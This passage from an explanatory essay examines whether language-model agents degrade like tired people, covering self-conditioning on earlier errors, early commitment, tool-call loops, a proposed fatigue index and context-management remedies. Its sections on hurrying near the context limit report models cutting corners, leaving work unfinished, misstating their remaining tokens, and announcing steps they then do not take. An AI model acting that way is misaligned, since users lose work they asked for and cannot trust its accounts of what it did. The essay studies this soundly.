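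A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a model starts by assigning a 95% probability that it is continuing the work of a careful writer, who gets 1% of answers wrong, and a 5% probability that the writer is careless and gets 30% wrong. If it imitates the two writers in proportion to these probabilities, and updates them after each answer, its first answer has a 2.5% chance of being wrong. After ten answers, the chance that the next is wrong is 1% if the ten contained no errors, 3% if they contained one, 23% if two and 30% if three.

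In this calculation, the error rates of individual runs diverge, but the average across all runs stays at 2.5% because the improvement in clean runs balances the decline in the others. Imitation alone would therefore not produce the drop in average performance that Sinha and colleagues measured. Something else, such as a longer context, must add errors, which imitation can then multiply.

Changing one word in a model's earlier answer can change the odds of its later answers. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) gave 22 open models pairs of questions on the same topic, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong set the first answer to either yes or no, so the two versions of each conversation differed by a single token, and then measured how the odds of the second answer changed. Most of the effect depended on one "direction" in the model's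 internal activity, a pattern of numbers that separates a yes from a no. Removing this direction left at most 17% of the effect.

The second answer did not always move towards the first. In one small model, a push along this direction moved the second answer the opposite way for 96% of questions. The questions also required judgement rather than arithmetic, so the experiment shows one way self-conditioning could work but does not prove that the running-sum errors arose this way.

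### What thinking changes

Sinha and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which write out their reasoning before each answer. Self-conditioning disappeared, and accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations for why thinking models are protected from their own earlier errors. Reinforcement learning rewards these models for completing tasks correctly, which may weaken their tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. Alternatively, the protection may come from deleting the reasoning from earlier turns, so that the model thinks about each turn independently. The reasoning they inspected did not refer back to earlier answers. A model that ignores its last total has to add up all the numbers again, so errors in earlier totals cannot affect its answer.

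When the experimenters prompted Gemma3 models to reason step by step, errors in the history still lowered accuracy. But these models lacked Qwen3's training in thinking and also kept their old reasoning in context, so either difference could explain the result. Deleting the old reasoning made the models stop reasoning, apparently because they imitated the bare answers left in their history.

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the first explanation. Wu and colleagues trained models on reasoning that contained artificial errors and corrections, without using reinforcement learning. The models hardly improved, and even when they caught one of their own errors, they often repeated it. Wu and colleagues think the artificial errors differed too much from the models' real ones, whereas reinforcement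 learning lets a model practise on its own errors.

Sinha and colleagues also tried removing older turns from the history. Gemma3 12B did better the fewer recent turns it was given, which is possible in a running sum because only the last total matters. But removing turns both hides earlier errors and shortens the context, so this test does not separate the two effects.

When asked to check their earlier totals, Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checking filled up their context and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply. Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

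### Wrong solutions to harder problems

Thinking gives less protection on harder problems. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a problem with one or two wrong solutions and told them to check these before writing their own. The table shows average scores on four sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Model | No wrong solution | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
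|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 47% | 45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% | 21% |

Qwen3-32B lost 16 points, although wrong totals had not affected Qwen3 thinking models in the running sum, possibly because a wrong solution, unlike a wrong total, contains reasoning to follow. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025, lost two or three points. Some of that may be noise, since each set had only 10 to 21 problems. The wrong solutions also came from weaker models, so these two may have recognised the mistakes easily.

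Cheng and colleagues studied how the wrong solutions influenced the models, using a puzzle in which four numbers must be combined to make 24. A program can compare the structure of any two attempts. After reading a wrong attempt, the models wrote solutions that resembled it more closely than their usual ones did. On most tests, accuracy still dropped when the prompt stated that the earlier solution was wrong. Some models largely recovered when they had identified the error themselves, but GPT-OSS-20B did not. When it repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy fell from round to round.

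Errors do not always spread. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers inserted an error into a model's reasoning and had the model continue. The model corrected the error in 27% of cases and reached the right answer without correcting it in another 45%. In the remaining 28%, the error led to a wrong answer. Under a simpler scoring method, that share was 43%.

None of these studies repeats the running-sum experiment on a model from 2026, so they leave open how much self-conditioning current agents show.

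### Committing to an early answer

In a conversation, a model may answer before it has all the facts and then stick to that answer. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. In one conversation, the user first asked how long it would be before Jay was ready for a snowball fight, and only later explained that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60 and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes.

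Across six kinds of task, 15 models from 2025 or earlier scored on average 39% lower when they received an instruction piece by piece than when they received the complete instruction at the start. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the rest. When models received all the pieces at once as a list, they did almost as well as with the original instruction, so the rewording needed to split the instruction explains little of the loss.

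In a further test, the user restated every piece in a final turn, which raised GPT-4o's average score from 59% to 77%. The model scored 91% when the same kind of list opened a new conversation. It had all the facts in both cases, so the remaining gap of 14 points probably comes from the earlier turns.

The model's own early answers are a likely cause of its declining performance. On programming and mathematics tasks, conversations in which the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns scored an average of 31. When it waited until the last fifth, the average was 64. Models may have answered early on different kinds of problem, so this comparison does not prove that answering early lowered the scores. But the models' attempts also got longer as conversations went on, and even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written from complete instructions. This suggests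 that the models were patching old answers instead of starting again.

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) also traces most failures in such conversations to material carried over from the previous response. Models stuck to that response about as strongly when it was wrong as when it was right. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the failures to a mismatch between what users mean and what models take them to mean. Both explanations could be right if a model first misreads an incomplete request and then sticks to its misreading.

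Whatever its cause, the loss can occur even in a short conversation. Laban and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable as soon as the instruction was split in two. In May 2026, Chen, Wu and Leskovec wrote in *Found in Conversation* that even the leading models still had this problem. Their training method brought models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to between 92% and 100% of the performance they achieved with complete instructions.

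### Repeating a failed action

Agents can get stuck repeating actions as well as answers. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one unnamed model made exactly the same tool call at least three turns in a row in 29% of its runs, and another did so in 12%. One agent wrote "I am giving up" on two successive turns.

Sinha and colleagues looked for this pattern in failed runs on three tests of agents. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in 48% of the failures on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 20% on GAIA (questions that require web searches and other tools). They read other researchers' notes on each failure and counted the cases in which the agent kept repeating its mistakes. An agent may also repeat a mistake because it never understood the problem, so these estimates do not show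 that earlier mistakes caused later ones.

In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) measured how likely a model was to write a tool call that was bound to fail, both before the attempt and after the call and its error message were in the context. When the model chose between four calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 6% to 54%.

Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. This splits the change in the log-probability of repeating the call into two parts:

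total change = effect of the call's text + effect of the error message

The first part of the change, measured with a neutral acknowledgement, comes from the text itself, and the second part is what the error message adds. In the largest model, the text of the call accounted for 11.7 of the total change of 13.9. Across the experiments, the text accounted for 83% of the change. For tool calls, the error message made repetition slightly more likely, perhaps because it named the tool and the faulty argument again.

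Replacing the failed call with a short description of the error removed 76% of the effect, while an instruction not to repeat failed calls did not help. But all six models were very small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the effect was weaker in larger models of the same family, so the leading models may not show it at all.

Somewhat larger models do get stuck in loops. *DeLoop* (2026), which defines a loop as a repeated tool call that returns the same result, reports a loop rate of 57% for Qwen3-8B on one set of tasks. Training the model to prefer the actions that had eventually got it out of its own loops cut the rate to 6%.

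*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) gives an unreliable estimate that leaving a failed attempt in the context makes each step of the next attempt about seven times as likely to go wrong. The estimate is based on two figures from one company, whose coding agent solved 76.1% of tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If attempts were independent and all tasks equally hard, three attempts should have solved 98.6%.

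But tasks that an agent fails once are usually harder than average, so later attempts would often fail even without the earlier one in the context. Yang's comparison included an agent that started afresh on each attempt. By the same reasoning, it should have solved 87% of tasks within five attempts, but it solved 50%.

### Losing the goal

As a run gets longer, an agent may give more weight to its own earlier steps and less to its instructions. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, measured attention weights while agents worked on games, web shopping and household tasks. As the record grew, the share of attention on the model's own earlier responses rose, the share on the task instructions fell, and the share on incoming messages stayed about the same. Attention to earlier responses was concentrated at matching positions, so the tenth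 token of a new response, for example, drew especially on tokens around the tenth position in older ones.

Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, averaged 54 on eight kinds of task when it could read its whole history and 65 when it could read only the last six rounds. In a maze, the scores were 39 and 74. GPT-4o-mini's two averages differed by only about one point. A full history is longer as well as more repetitive, so these scores do not show how much of the loss comes from imitation.

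*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes a study of web agents that succeeded on 40% to 50% of short tasks but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks were placed in a longer history. The information they needed was still in the context. When the agents failed, they mostly lost track of the objective and repeated the same steps.

An agent's earlier errors and failed attempts are not always what stops it from succeeding, though. In an experiment with 20 attempts per condition, *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) found that giving agents a fresh context changed how they failed but did not raise their success rate.

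### How people respond to their errors

People can persist in an error too. Cheng and colleagues compare the influence of a wrong solution to anchoring, in which information continues to affect someone's judgement after they learn it is wrong. But people often slow down after noticing a mistake in a quick reaction task, which psychologists call post-error slowing. They may be taking more care, or the mistake may have distracted them. The running-sum models that had to answer without reasoning had no comparable way to take more time over the next step.

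Sinha and colleagues contrast the models' decline with the way people usually improve through practice. The contrast holds for someone learning a task, but not for someone on a long watch.

A radar operator who misses an echo usually never finds out, so one miss is unlikely to cause the next in the way that self-conditioning does. When experimenters tell people how well they are doing, performance often improves, as it did in Mackworth's laboratory and in two of Robison's three experiments. But a record of errors made many models perform worse, even when it was labeled as wrong. One difference is that a score contains no wrong answers for a person to copy.

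Neither depletion nor boredom can explain self-conditioning. The model had done none of the work in the rewritten histories, and the correct and faulty histories were equally long and monotonous. Depletion or boredom should therefore have lowered accuracy equally after both, but the very large models were nearly perfect after a correct history and less accurate after a faulty one. Correcting the answers in the history was enough to restore these models' accuracy, whereas correcting a radar operator's log would not refresh the operator.

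## Whether a language model has anything that can tire

The running-sum models kept only the record of their earlier work. Most agents built on language models also keep only such a record, and this is the basis of an argument that they have nothing that could tire.

### The argument from fixed weights

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. In nearly all current agents, the weights do not change during a run. At each point, the model gives every possible next token a probability:

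P(next token) = f(W, x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

W stands for the weights and x₁ to xₙ for the tokens in the context, in order. The formula has no variable for hours worked or steps taken, which appear in it only if they are recorded in the tokens.

Suppose an agent has taken 500 steps in six hours. An engineer copies its whole context, token for token, into a new session of the same model and asks both sessions for step 501. The model receives the same input in both, so it returns the same probabilities. If the old session has an 8% chance of making a mistake at this step, so does the new one, even though it did none of the first 500 steps.

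Besides the text, the software stores the keys and values that the attention mechanism has already computed for each token, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Each entry in this cache depends only on the weights, the token and the tokens before it, so the cache holds no internal condition separate from the text, even though it grows throughout a run. If the engineer deleted the cache and had the model process the text again, it would compute the same keys and values.

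Anthropic keeps the log of a run outside the harness, so if the harness crashes, a new one can fetch the log and continue from the last event. If a long run also affected the model in some way the log didn't record, the restarted agent would lack that effect.

A longer context can still lower an agent's accuracy, and so can a record of earlier errors. But if an agent gets worse while its weights stay fixed, something in its text or its surroundings must have changed.

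### Where two copies can differ

Two copies of an agent with identical probabilities can still act differently, because the software usually picks each token at random in proportion to its probability. If one tool call has a 90% chance and another has 10%, the two copies will choose differently 18% of the time. A fair test of the argument would therefore compare error rates over many copies.

The probabilities can also differ slightly because computers round numbers. In a common number format, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ comes to 0 when worked from left to right, but 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ + 1 comes to 1. The order of additions inside a model can depend on the hardware and on how many requests it processes at once. It can also change when a history is pasted in, because the model processes the pasted text in large blocks, whereas the original agent produced much of it one token at a time. These small differences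 can decide a near tie between two tokens, and the runs may then diverge. But there is no obvious reason for rounding to make an agent steadily worse.

An exact copy of a session must include text that users may never see. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* explains that newer Claude models keep their written reasoning in context by default, while many older ones discard it at later turns. Pasting only the visible conversation into a newer model therefore leaves out that reasoning. The copy must also keep the markers showing who wrote what, since a model may respond differently to its own earlier answer than to the same words in a user's message.

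Over 500 steps, an agent may also change its surroundings by breaking a program, filling a disk or saving notes to a file. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), by Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, describes a model that often wrote such notes unprompted, particularly near the end of its context window. The notes sometimes left out important details of the task, and performance suffered when Cognition relied on them alone. Bad notes can harm later work even after the original text has left the context window. But they affect the model only when it reads them, and it would read the same notes in a new session with the same files.

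Timestamps put information about elapsed time into a model's context. A model might act differently after reading that it is 3 a.m. or that six hours have passed, perhaps because people write differently about late hours. An experimenter can separate the effect of this text from the effect of elapsed time simply by changing the timestamps without waiting.

The provider may also change the instructions or the model during a run. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports cutting more than 80% of the standing instructions in its coding tool, Claude Code, for some newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. A run in progress during such a change could continue under different instructions. If Claude Fable 5 declines a request, developers can have it sent to Claude Opus 4.8, which has different weights. A sudden drop in quality at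 step 300 might come from such a switch between models.

The argument fails for a system that updates its weights as it works. Its later answers could depend on experience that no longer appears in the context, so copying the text would not reproduce its state. It might get worse during a run, for example by training on its own mistakes. It would still be unclear whether to call this fatigue, since an engineer could undo it by loading a saved copy of the earlier weights.

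### Does a person's state not depend on history too?

A critic might object that a radar operator's tiredness also depends entirely on what has happened so far, since a second person with an identical body and past would be just as tired. If dependence on history rules out fatigue in a model, it should also rule it out in people.

An operator's earlier work leaves effects in the body that are separate from any written record. A rested operator who reads the log of a colleague's two-hour watch does not become as tired as the colleague, and tearing pages out of the log does not rest the colleague. When a model has fixed weights, giving its context to a fresh copy transfers everything that the earlier steps left in the model, and deleting part of the context immediately changes the model's next predictions.

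The critic could answer that the context corresponds to the operator's brain, not to the log. On this view, a context full of errors is a tired state, and editing it is like operating on the brain. That use of the word is consistent with the formula. But this kind of tiredness could be copied into new sessions that had done no work, and it would be unchanged after a week's pause. In the theories of human vigilance, the decline comes from doing the task.

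Each step an agent takes does use up some of the space in its context window. If the input is too long, the request fails, and if the model reaches the limit while writing, its output stops. Until then, the amount of unused space has no direct effect on the next token. Similarly, writing on page 90 of a notebook is no harder if the notebook has 100 pages than if it has 500, although a writer who counts the remaining pages may start to write less.

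### An index of "cognitive fatigue"

The Fatigue Index that Marwah and colleagues propose combines three signals, measured while the model writes.

| Signal | What it measures | What raises the index | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt attention (A) | Share of attention in the model's last layer that goes to up to 64 tokens of the prompt | Low attention | 0.40 |
| Entropy (E) | How widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens | A value outside the range 3.8 to 5.0 | 0.35 |
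| Drift (D) | Distance between the model's current internal activity and its activity at the end of the prompt | Large distance | 0.25 |

At each measured token t, the index is:

FI(t) = 0.40 φ_A(A) + 0.35 φ_E(E) + 0.25 φ_D(D)

The φ functions scale each signal from 0 to 1, where 1 is worst. For attention, φ is 1 − A. For drift, it is the distance divided by a fixed maximum. For entropy, it is zero inside the healthy range and the shortfall divided by 3.8 below it. If a model gives 10% of its attention to the prompt, has an entropy of 1.9 and has drifted half the maximum distance, its index is 0.40 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.66.

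Marwah and colleagues report in their summary that the index predicts "task degradation" in their nine small models with an AUROC of 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detailed test used one model, OPT-2.7B, on one set of questions, and the index had an AUROC of 0.976.

In that test, an answer counted as bad if it was in the most repetitive quarter, where at least 60% of the tokens repeated earlier strings of words. This definition makes the high score less impressive, because repetition itself raises the index. Once a model has written the same sentence several times, the next word is easy to predict, so entropy is low and the index rises. Entropy alone scored 0.954, so adding the other signals gained only 0.022.

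Over whole answers, the correlation between the index and repetition was between 0.82 and 0.86 on three sets of questions, but it fell to about 0.4 when Marwah and colleagues used only the first 20 tokens. The index may therefore give some warning before repetition starts, but most of its success comes from text that is already visibly repetitive. Marwah and colleagues acknowledge that entropy and repetition overlap, and they do not claim that the index detects invented facts or ignored instructions.

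Prompt attention has the largest weight but scored only 0.307 by itself. A score below 0.5 means the signal pointed the wrong way. Attention to the prompt was expected to be lower in the most repetitive answers, but it tended to be higher. Marwah and colleagues keep the large weight because they consider prompt attention important for following instructions, which this test did not measure.

The healthy range for entropy is also doubtful. The nine models' average entropies ran from 0.31 to 3.59, all below the range's minimum of 3.8, so the index counts every model's typical prediction as too confident. But low entropy can be healthy. After "The capital of France is", for example, a good model should give one word nearly all the probability. Llama-2-13B-Chat had the lowest average because it kept producing standard refusals. Marwah and colleagues call this "safety fatigue", but it isn't a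 decline if the model refuses from the beginning.

The timing also fits fatigue poorly. Answers were at most 120 tokens long, under about a hundred words, and the index jumped within the first five tokens before rising more slowly. Part of the jump comes from the definition of drift, which is zero at the end of the prompt and must grow as soon as the model's activity changes. In another test, attention to the prompt was close to zero throughout when the context had 1,446 tokens, but much higher when it had 192. The longer text seems to have diluted attention from the start, before the model had written much.

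Marwah and colleagues call the term "cognitive fatigue" "an intentional analogy" and warn against taking it literally. The index could still be useful for detecting repetitive text in small models. The demonstration system *Chatsparent* (2026) uses the same signals and weights to intervene when a chatbot's score gets too high. Marwah and colleagues leave open whether interventions triggered by the index improve the text.

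### What agents write when they give up

An agent can also produce the language of fatigue. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which children choose between one treat now and two if they wait. At each of 20 steps, the agent received a message with the number of minutes that had passed, and could reply that it was waiting or that it was eating the marshmallow. Eating it ended the run. The experiment had 84,540 runs on eight models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-3.1.

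Agents ate early in 14,025 runs, about one in six. Bogdanov and colleagues had another model sort the reasons these agents wrote just before eating, and two people checked a sample of 200. In the first few minutes, 43% of the reasons were about craving or impulse. From minute 14, that share was 16%. Agents weighed costs against benefits in 42% of these later reasons and mentioned tiredness, boredom or accumulated effort in 20%. Tiredness accounted for 11% of reasons over the whole experiment.

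The agents' behaviour followed a different course. They were most likely to give up at the very start, and about a third of all failures came at the first opportunity. After that the risk was generally low, although it rose again near the end for Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small, which also mentioned tiredness more often than most. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which gave a third of all the reasons, failed mostly in the first minutes. Some of the change in reasons over time may therefore reflect which models were giving up at each stage.

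The 20-minute wait and the marshmallow existed only in the messages. Human writing contains many complaints of boredom after a long wait and few after one minute, so a model trained on it is likely to produce words about tiredness when the context states that 17 minutes have passed. Bogdanov and colleagues favour this explanation over real depletion. They add that the task may encourage such words, because late in the wait there is little to write about except the time already spent.

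The reasons also changed with the role the experimenters assigned. Agents told to act as children cited impulse 54% of the time, and agents told to act as older people cited costs and benefits 64% of the time. The weights were the same for both roles, so the difference came from a few words in the prompt.

The reasons agents give can be only loosely related to what they do. In another comparison, agents that could not see what others were doing mentioned tiredness in 13% of their reasons, against 8% for agents that could, but the two groups gave up at almost the same rate. If tiredness had been making agents give up, we would expect the group that mentioned it more to give up more often, unless something else offset the difference.

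The cost-benefit reasons are also odd, because the case for waiting should get stronger as the end approaches. At minute 1, an agent must wait 19 more minutes to double its reward, while at minute 17 it must wait only three. Agents that gave these reasons late in the run may have been writing a plausible justification for a choice that had some other cause.

Reasons given late were also more likely to contradict themselves, with 2.8% containing statements both for waiting and for eating, compared with 0.8% of early reasons. This could suggest muddled reasoning, but an agent that has waited 15 minutes also has more cause to mention the case for waiting before it gives up.

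A simple follow-up would start new agents at minute 17, with a history copied from earlier runs. If the fixed-weights argument is right, they should give up and mention tiredness as often as the original agents did. The experimenters could then rename the minutes "rounds" or remove the count to find out which words in the history produce the talk of tiredness.

### Hurrying near the context limit

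Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to wrap up early near its context limit affected its actions as well as its text. According to Cognition, it sometimes took shortcuts or left work incomplete when plenty of space remained. It also consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, though it gave precise figures. Instructions at the start of the conversation did not stop it from wrapping up early, so Cognition repeated them at the end of the prompt.

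Sonnet 4.5 got its information about its context limit at least partly from text. Anthropic's software gives the model the size of its context window at the start and the number of tokens remaining after each tool call, such as 165,000 of 200,000. This text can affect the model's next action in the same way as any other text in the context.

Cognition switched on a context window of a million tokens but capped the agent's use at 200,000. The agent then behaved normally, although it had no more usable space than before. If the tokens already used had worn the model down, a larger nominal limit should have made no difference. However, Cognition gives no figures, and the setting might have changed something else about the model.

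This looks more like withdrawn effort than depletion, because the model could still do the work and did so when the stated limit was higher. A student who is wrongly told that an exam ends in five minutes will rush the last answers without being more tired. The comparison with human effort withdrawal is loose, though, because in the opportunity-cost model people put less effort into a task when something else seems more worthwhile, whereas the agent seems to be responding to a deadline. Training may have taught it to do so, since an agent that runs out of space before it delivers anything has failed. Cognition suspected that training also explained why the model made fewer parallel tool calls as it neared the limit.

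The behaviour varies between models. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing it. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide to a 2026 model, describes rare cases in very long sessions where the model trims its work or suggests a new session, most often when the harness shows it a countdown of remaining tokens. The guide advises developers to hide the count or, if they must show it, to add that there is ample space left.

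Fable 5 can also stop early without a countdown. Late in a long session, it occasionally writes what it will do next, then ends its turn without doing it. It usually resumes the work when the user replies "continue", so it has not lost the ability to do it.

According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 automatically track their remaining context space, and Anthropic has retired Sonnet 4.5 from its own platforms. Developers can still add their own countdown to newer models.

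### Looking for a controlled test

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem more systematically, using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with n disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 12 disks need at least 4,095. Six models from 2025, including Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini, attempted 270 puzzles each. The puzzles fitted within the models' token limits, but a panel of other models judged whether each answer expressed worry about running out of tokens.

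After adjusting for the model and the number of disks, Igbinedion and colleagues found that accuracy was 15 percentage points lower in answers that expressed worry. Correct answers that expressed worry were also about 2,300 tokens longer. The extra length does not fit the simple explanation that the model was hurrying to save tokens, since hurrying should have made the answers shorter.

These are comparisons between answers that happened to express worry and answers that did not. Some puzzles may be harder than others with the same number of disks, and a model that is already making mistakes may be more likely to write that the task is too long, so the worry could be a sign of failure instead of its cause.

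Igbinedion and colleagues suggest that models express worry because they overestimate how many tokens a solution needs. Estimates averaged 24% too high for answers that expressed worry and 19% too low for the rest. But the experimenters asked for the estimate only after the model had answered. A model that had stopped before solving the problem might have estimated the length of the full solution, which would be longer than what it had written.

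Sonnet 4.5 also fits poorly. Its behaviour gave rise to the nickname "context anxiety", yet worry about tokens accompanied only 11% of its failures, compared with 73% for the older Sonnet 3.7 and 66% for DeepSeek R1. Declining to write out thousands of moves in a single answer may be a different problem from rushing to finish a job after hours of work.

Igbinedion and colleagues then tried to remove the worry by fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on correct solutions that contained no expressions of worry. They trained it on puzzles with even numbers of disks and tested it on puzzles with odd numbers.

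| Disks | Worry before training | Worry after | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 97% | 97% |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 77% | 83% |
| 7 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 3% | 7% |

Worry fell by about half, so training can change this habit. Accuracy rose only slightly, by two correct answers out of 30 with five disks and one out of 30 with seven. If worry had been the main obstacle with seven disks, halving it should have helped much more. Training on all correct solutions, including those that expressed worry, cut accuracy with five disks to 47%, which suggests that the choice of examples matters, though the reason is unclear.

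On a different task, finding the shortest path through a small grid, the trained model solved 30% of puzzles instead of 3%. The version trained on all correct solutions reached 23%, so most of the gain did not depend on leaving out the worried examples.

A cleaner experiment would change only the stated limit. Researchers could make many copies of a coding run at one point, then tell some copies that 20,000 tokens remain and others that 800,000 do. They could repeat this with a short history and a long one. If agents cut corners whenever the stated number is small, even after a short history, the number is the cause. If they cut corners after a long history whatever the number, the length or content of the history is a better explanation.

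## What restores performance in people and in agents

Testing remedies is another way to find out what causes a decline. If a half-hour break restores a radar operator's performance but not an agent's, the two declines probably have different causes.

### Remedies for people

The table compares what the main theories predict for five remedies with what experimenters have found.

| Remedy | Resource depletion | Effort withdrawal | Monotony | Observed |
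|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | Restores lost capacity | Helps if the task seems more worthwhile afterwards | Helps by interrupting the routine | Performance recovers, sometimes fully |
| Feedback | Raises performance but does not slow the decline | Slows or stops the decline | Helps only if it makes the task less dull | Often slows the decline, sometimes has no effect |
| Reward | Raises performance but does not slow the decline | Slows or stops the decline | Has little effect | Often helps, but the benefit can be brief or partial |
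| Slower pace | Slows the decline | No clear prediction | Makes the decline worse | Detections are higher and usually fall less |
| More frequent signals | No benefit | Slows the decline, because watching pays off more often | Slows the decline | Observers catch a larger share and are less cautious; any effect on sensitivity is uncertain |

All three theories can explain why rest helps, so its benefit does little to distinguish between them. But Robison and colleagues found that feedback slowed the decline in two of their three experiments, which counts against depletion as the only cause. They also cite 11 papers in which rewards for good performance improved vigilance.

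A slower pace helps even though it gives observers less to do, which counts against monotony as the only cause of the decline. The effect of more frequent signals is harder to interpret, because a higher hit rate may only reflect a lower criterion for reporting a signal.

Feedback can improve performance even after it stops. Robison and colleagues describe an experiment by Warm's team in which people repeated a reaction task without feedback. Those who had received feedback the first time did better than those who had not, although both groups' performance still declined during the session. An agent with fixed weights can't carry what it learned from feedback into a new context unless the agent or its harness has written it down.

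### Remedies for agents

For agents, the accounts to compare are the context-length effect, self-conditioning and the possibility that agents tire as people do.

| Remedy | Human-like fatigue | Context-length effect | Self-conditioning | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle time, context unchanged | Helps | No effect | No effect | Untested |
| Fresh, short context | No effect without a pause | Helps if it keeps what the task needs | Helps if it leaves out old errors | Mixed results |
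| Compaction | No effect without a pause | Helps if the summary keeps what the task needs | Helps if the summary leaves out old errors | More correct answers in web searches, but more unfinished runs |
| Corrected history of the same length | No effect | No effect | Helps | Helped models from 2025 that answered without reasoning; untested on current models |
| External checks | Catch errors without making new ones rarer | Catch errors without making new ones rarer | Make later errors rarer if they correct the record | Better final answers; effect on later steps untested |

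If its weights and context don't change, a model should give the same probabilities after a night's pause as after a one-second pause. A pause could still help for other reasons, such as giving a slow download time to finish. Slowing the pace of events should help only if they were arriving faster than the agent could respond.

A fresh context should work immediately, with no pause, but it helps an agent only if it keeps the information the task needs.

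Suppose an agent makes an error on 10% of steps with its full history, and on 2% with a short context that contains everything it needs. If the short context lacks a necessary fact on a share m of steps, and the agent always fails on those steps, then:

error rate = 2% + 98% × m

If m is 5%, the error rate is 6.9%, so the short context helps. If m is 10%, the error rate is 11.8%, and the agent would have done better with its full history. The two approaches have the same error rate when m is about 8%.

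### Why removing history can help or hurt

This trade-off can reconcile two results that seem to conflict. Sinha and colleagues found that removing older turns made a model more accurate at keeping a running sum, while Mittal found that agents' success fell faster when their history was shortened.

In the running sum, only the latest total matters, so dropping older turns removed errors and extra text but nothing useful. In Mittal's tasks, the shortened history was the most recent turns and a brief record of the current state. If that record was wrong or incomplete, the agent could no longer look up the earlier instructions.

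The two studies also measure success differently. Sinha and colleagues scored each update separately, while Mittal's comparison scored the final answer, so one wrong balance could make the whole task a failure. With the full history, the agent might notice the mistake and recalculate the balance from the original instructions, but with the shortened history it could not. Shortening the history could therefore make each update more accurate and still lower the share of tasks that succeed.

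Researchers could test this explanation by repeating Mittal's account-balance task with the old turns replaced by a complete list of the agent's current balances, including any errors, and scoring each update separately. If lost information explains Mittal's result, accuracy per update should be at least as high with this list as with the full history.

### Summaries in long searches

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four large open models, including Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-5.0, as agents that answer hard questions by searching through many pages. As runs got longer, the agents more often gave up or gave a wrong answer while admitting they were unsure, well before they ran out of context.

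Hard questions also lead to longer searches, so this pattern alone does not show that the growing context was the cause. Xia and colleagues therefore had two of the models attempt the same questions with parts of their history removed. When the agents could see only the latest three rounds, they almost never gave up or guessed wrongly, but many more runs ended without an answer.

Removing only the agents' earlier reasoning also made them give up or guess wrongly less often, even though their contexts became longer. On one set of questions, Qwen's average context grew from 58,000 to 72,000 tokens because the agent searched for longer. Context length therefore cannot be the only cause of these failures. The result fits self-conditioning, since the removed reasoning would have included comments on failed searches, but the experiment did not separate those comments from the rest of the reasoning.

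Xia and colleagues then compared ways of managing the context. The table shows some of Qwen's results on 100 questions from BrowseComp, a difficult web-search test, with five attempts per question.

| Method | Correct | Gave up, or unsure and wrong | No answer within the limit | Average tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the full history | 35% | 53% | 0% | 22 |
| Keep only the latest three rounds of tool results | 44% | 34% | 4% | 41 |
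| Summarise at 32,000 tokens | 47% | 2% | 38% | 58 |
| Combine these two methods | 48% | 16% | 18% | 47 |
| Give parts of the search to other agents | 54% | 6% | 30% | 57 |

With summaries, the share of runs that ended in giving up or an unsure wrong answer fell by 51 percentage points, but the share of correct answers rose by only 12. Most of the remaining 39 points became unfinished runs. Summarising at 64,000 tokens instead of 32,000 left accuracy almost unchanged at 45%, though more agents gave up or gave unsure wrong answers and fewer ran out of turns.

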